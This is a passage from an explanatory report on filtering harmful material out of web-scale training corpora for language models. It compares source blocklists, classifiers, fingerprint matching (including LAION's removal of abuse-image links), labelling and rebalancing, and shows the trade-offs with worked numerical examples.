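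*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of leakage. The team built a model for 34 European languages and removed sites on lists of banned propaganda sources, including Latvia's official list, from the training data, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and removed the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. These clusters held about 5% of the Russian documents.

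The second step probably removed a lot of propaganda the lists had missed, but it must also have removed independent reporting on the war and ordinary writing by gay people. The team doesn't report how much of the removed text was harmless or how hostile the remaining text on these subjects was.

### Tools for auditing a corpus

Hagar and Bandy report how much each website contributed to 96 snapshots of Common Crawl before any filtering. Their tables of page addresses show which pages three finished corpora kept. The C4 table, *c4 en urls*, has one row per document and lists only the corpus's name and the page's address.

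A curator can match a list against these addresses to see which entries would remove the most documents, or to check whether a listed site is still in a corpus. But the addresses don't show how harmful the pages are, or which filter removed a missing page.

Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, which labels each web page with one of 24 topics, such as politics or health, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. A curator could compare the labels before and after applying a list to see whether it mainly removes one kind of text, such as discussions about health.

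Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of a quality filter's benefit came from changing this mix. They matched the filter's proportions of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each. This gave 84% of the average improvement from one filter and 35% from another. A curator could test a source list the same way, by choosing random pages in the proportions the list produces. If those pages had the same harm share as the corpus filtered with the list, the change in mix would explain the result.

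The *Olmo 3* team used a faster version of WebOrganizer to sort the documents that passed its blocklist by topic. WebOrganizer has a label for adult content, and the documents with that label would give a rough idea of what the list missed. The labels are coarse, however, since "politics" could cover both a racist forum and a newspaper.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs |
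|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the largest listed sites | Large sites listed by mistake | Hours of reading |
| Sending listed pages to a classifier | Loss of harmless text | Computing time and some missed harm |
| Extending a listing to copies | Mirrors and reprints | Loss of harmless text that a listed site copied |
| Matching fingerprints | Known items at any address | Someone has to collect the fingerprints |
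| Labelling text | Loss of knowledge about harmful text | Harmful text stays in the corpus |
| Adding good text on the same subject | A worse conditional rate | Finding or writing the text |
| Dating and renewing the list | New and changed sites | Regular maintenance |

The obvious first step is to inspect the largest sites, because a few of them can account for most of a list's damage. Inspecting every site is impossible: in their 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 pages and 14.7 million smaller ones. Bergmanis and colleagues looked at the 300 most common sites in each language. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch project that sorted sites by the amount of text, checked the copyright licences of those with more than 250,000 words, and kept only the sites that passed. Checking the largest sites first would also suit a list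 of harmful sites.

A curator can send pages from listed sources to a classifier, treating a listing as a reason for suspicion, not as proof. In the running example, the listed sources hold 5,000 harmful documents and 45,000 harmless ones. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly drops 5% of the harmless ones. If nothing has copies elsewhere, the harm share falls to 1.56%, compared with 1.58% if the curator deletes everything from those sources, although the classifier leaves 500 more harmful documents in the data. If all the dropped harmful documents come back as copies, the share stays at about 2.00% with the classifier but rises to 2.09% with full deletion.

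This would take little computing time, because the classifier reads only the listed pages. If those pages hold 1% of the text, even the slow classifier that Gowtham and colleagues timed would need 13 minutes per 100 billion tokens in the corpus. The filter may also need to be adapted to the material. Beam's developers found that standard rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in their final collections of web pages on mathematics, code and science, so they used separate rules for each.

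Neither method deals with mirrors. The builder can extend the listing to copies, as described earlier, but sending the copies to the classifier is safer than deleting them all.

### Matching known items by fingerprint

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. Identical files have the same code wherever they are stored, so a builder can remove a known item without knowing its location or looking at it.

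The German non-profit LAION used this method on LAION-5B, a public set of 5.8 billion links to images with captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse images, which LAION's original filters had missed. LAION withdrew the set and obtained 16.2 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada. LAION (2024) reports that it checked the set against these fingerprints and Thiel's and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead by then.

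The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, supplied fingerprints of images and web addresses. The image fingerprints found 17 matches and the address fingerprints found one. LAION doesn't give the number of addresses, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, but it shows that matching addresses alone would have missed most of the known images.

LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit, but that applies only to material the organisations knew about in July 2024. The fingerprints it used also change completely if someone resizes or recompresses an image, so altered copies could remain. Changing one word in a text likewise changes the fingerprint of the whole document, so the builder would also have to fingerprint short passages.

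Publishing the 2,236 links would have given people a directory of illegal images. LAION avoided this by also removing about 65 million other suspect links. People with old copies can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links led to images of abuse.

### Keeping, adding and renewing

Labelling suits text that a model should recognise but not imitate. Arnett and colleagues propose keeping mildly toxic passages with a content warning and rewriting the worst ones. This makes sense for old newspapers, where racist passages appear beside shipping news and banning the source would remove both. The warning markers in *Safety Pretraining*, discussed earlier, are better evidence that labels can change a model's behaviour.

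Adding harmless text about a group can lower the conditional rate. In the earlier example, 800 of the 7,000 documents about a group were hostile after the list was applied. Adding 1,000 harmless documents about the group would lower the rate from 11.4% to the original 10%, and adding 9,000 would lower it to 5%. The 800 hostile documents would still be there, so this is a poor remedy for material that does harm even in small amounts.

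Wettig and colleagues show that restoring the mix of topics and formats can undo a filter's side effects, at least for general ability. Filtering for educational pages lowered a model's score on a common-sense test from 57.5% to 56.0%. Rebalancing topics and formats while keeping the filter raised it to 62.5%.

A list also needs a date. Gowtham and colleagues cite the French list with the year 2024 and apply it to crawls from 2025, so it isn't clear which version they used. Ideally each entry would also have a start and an end date, because Common Crawl covers many years. If a local club's domain expires and becomes a casino site, an entry without dates would remove the club's old pages too.

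### Where a plain list is still the right choice

The case for blocking sites by address is clearest for malware and phishing. A malware site does its harm through a download, which a text classifier doesn't process, and a phishing page may copy a real bank's wording exactly, so the address is the best clue in both cases. *From Data to Device* also uses the French list to exclude fake news, but the case there is weaker because the same claims often appear on other sites.

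A plain list also suits sites that are almost wholly illegal. If 95% of their pages are harmful and the corpus average is 2%, the list would raise the corpus's share of harmful pages only when more than 99.8% of the harmful pages it removed reappeared elsewhere. These sites contain little harmless text to save, and checking their pages could itself be illegal. Curators can then use fingerprints to find copies of known illegal material at other addresses.

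For other legal sites, the builder can usually decide by reading 100 random pages. If nearly all are harmful, the builder can block the site. If only ten are, a classifier that filters individual pages will keep most of the rest.
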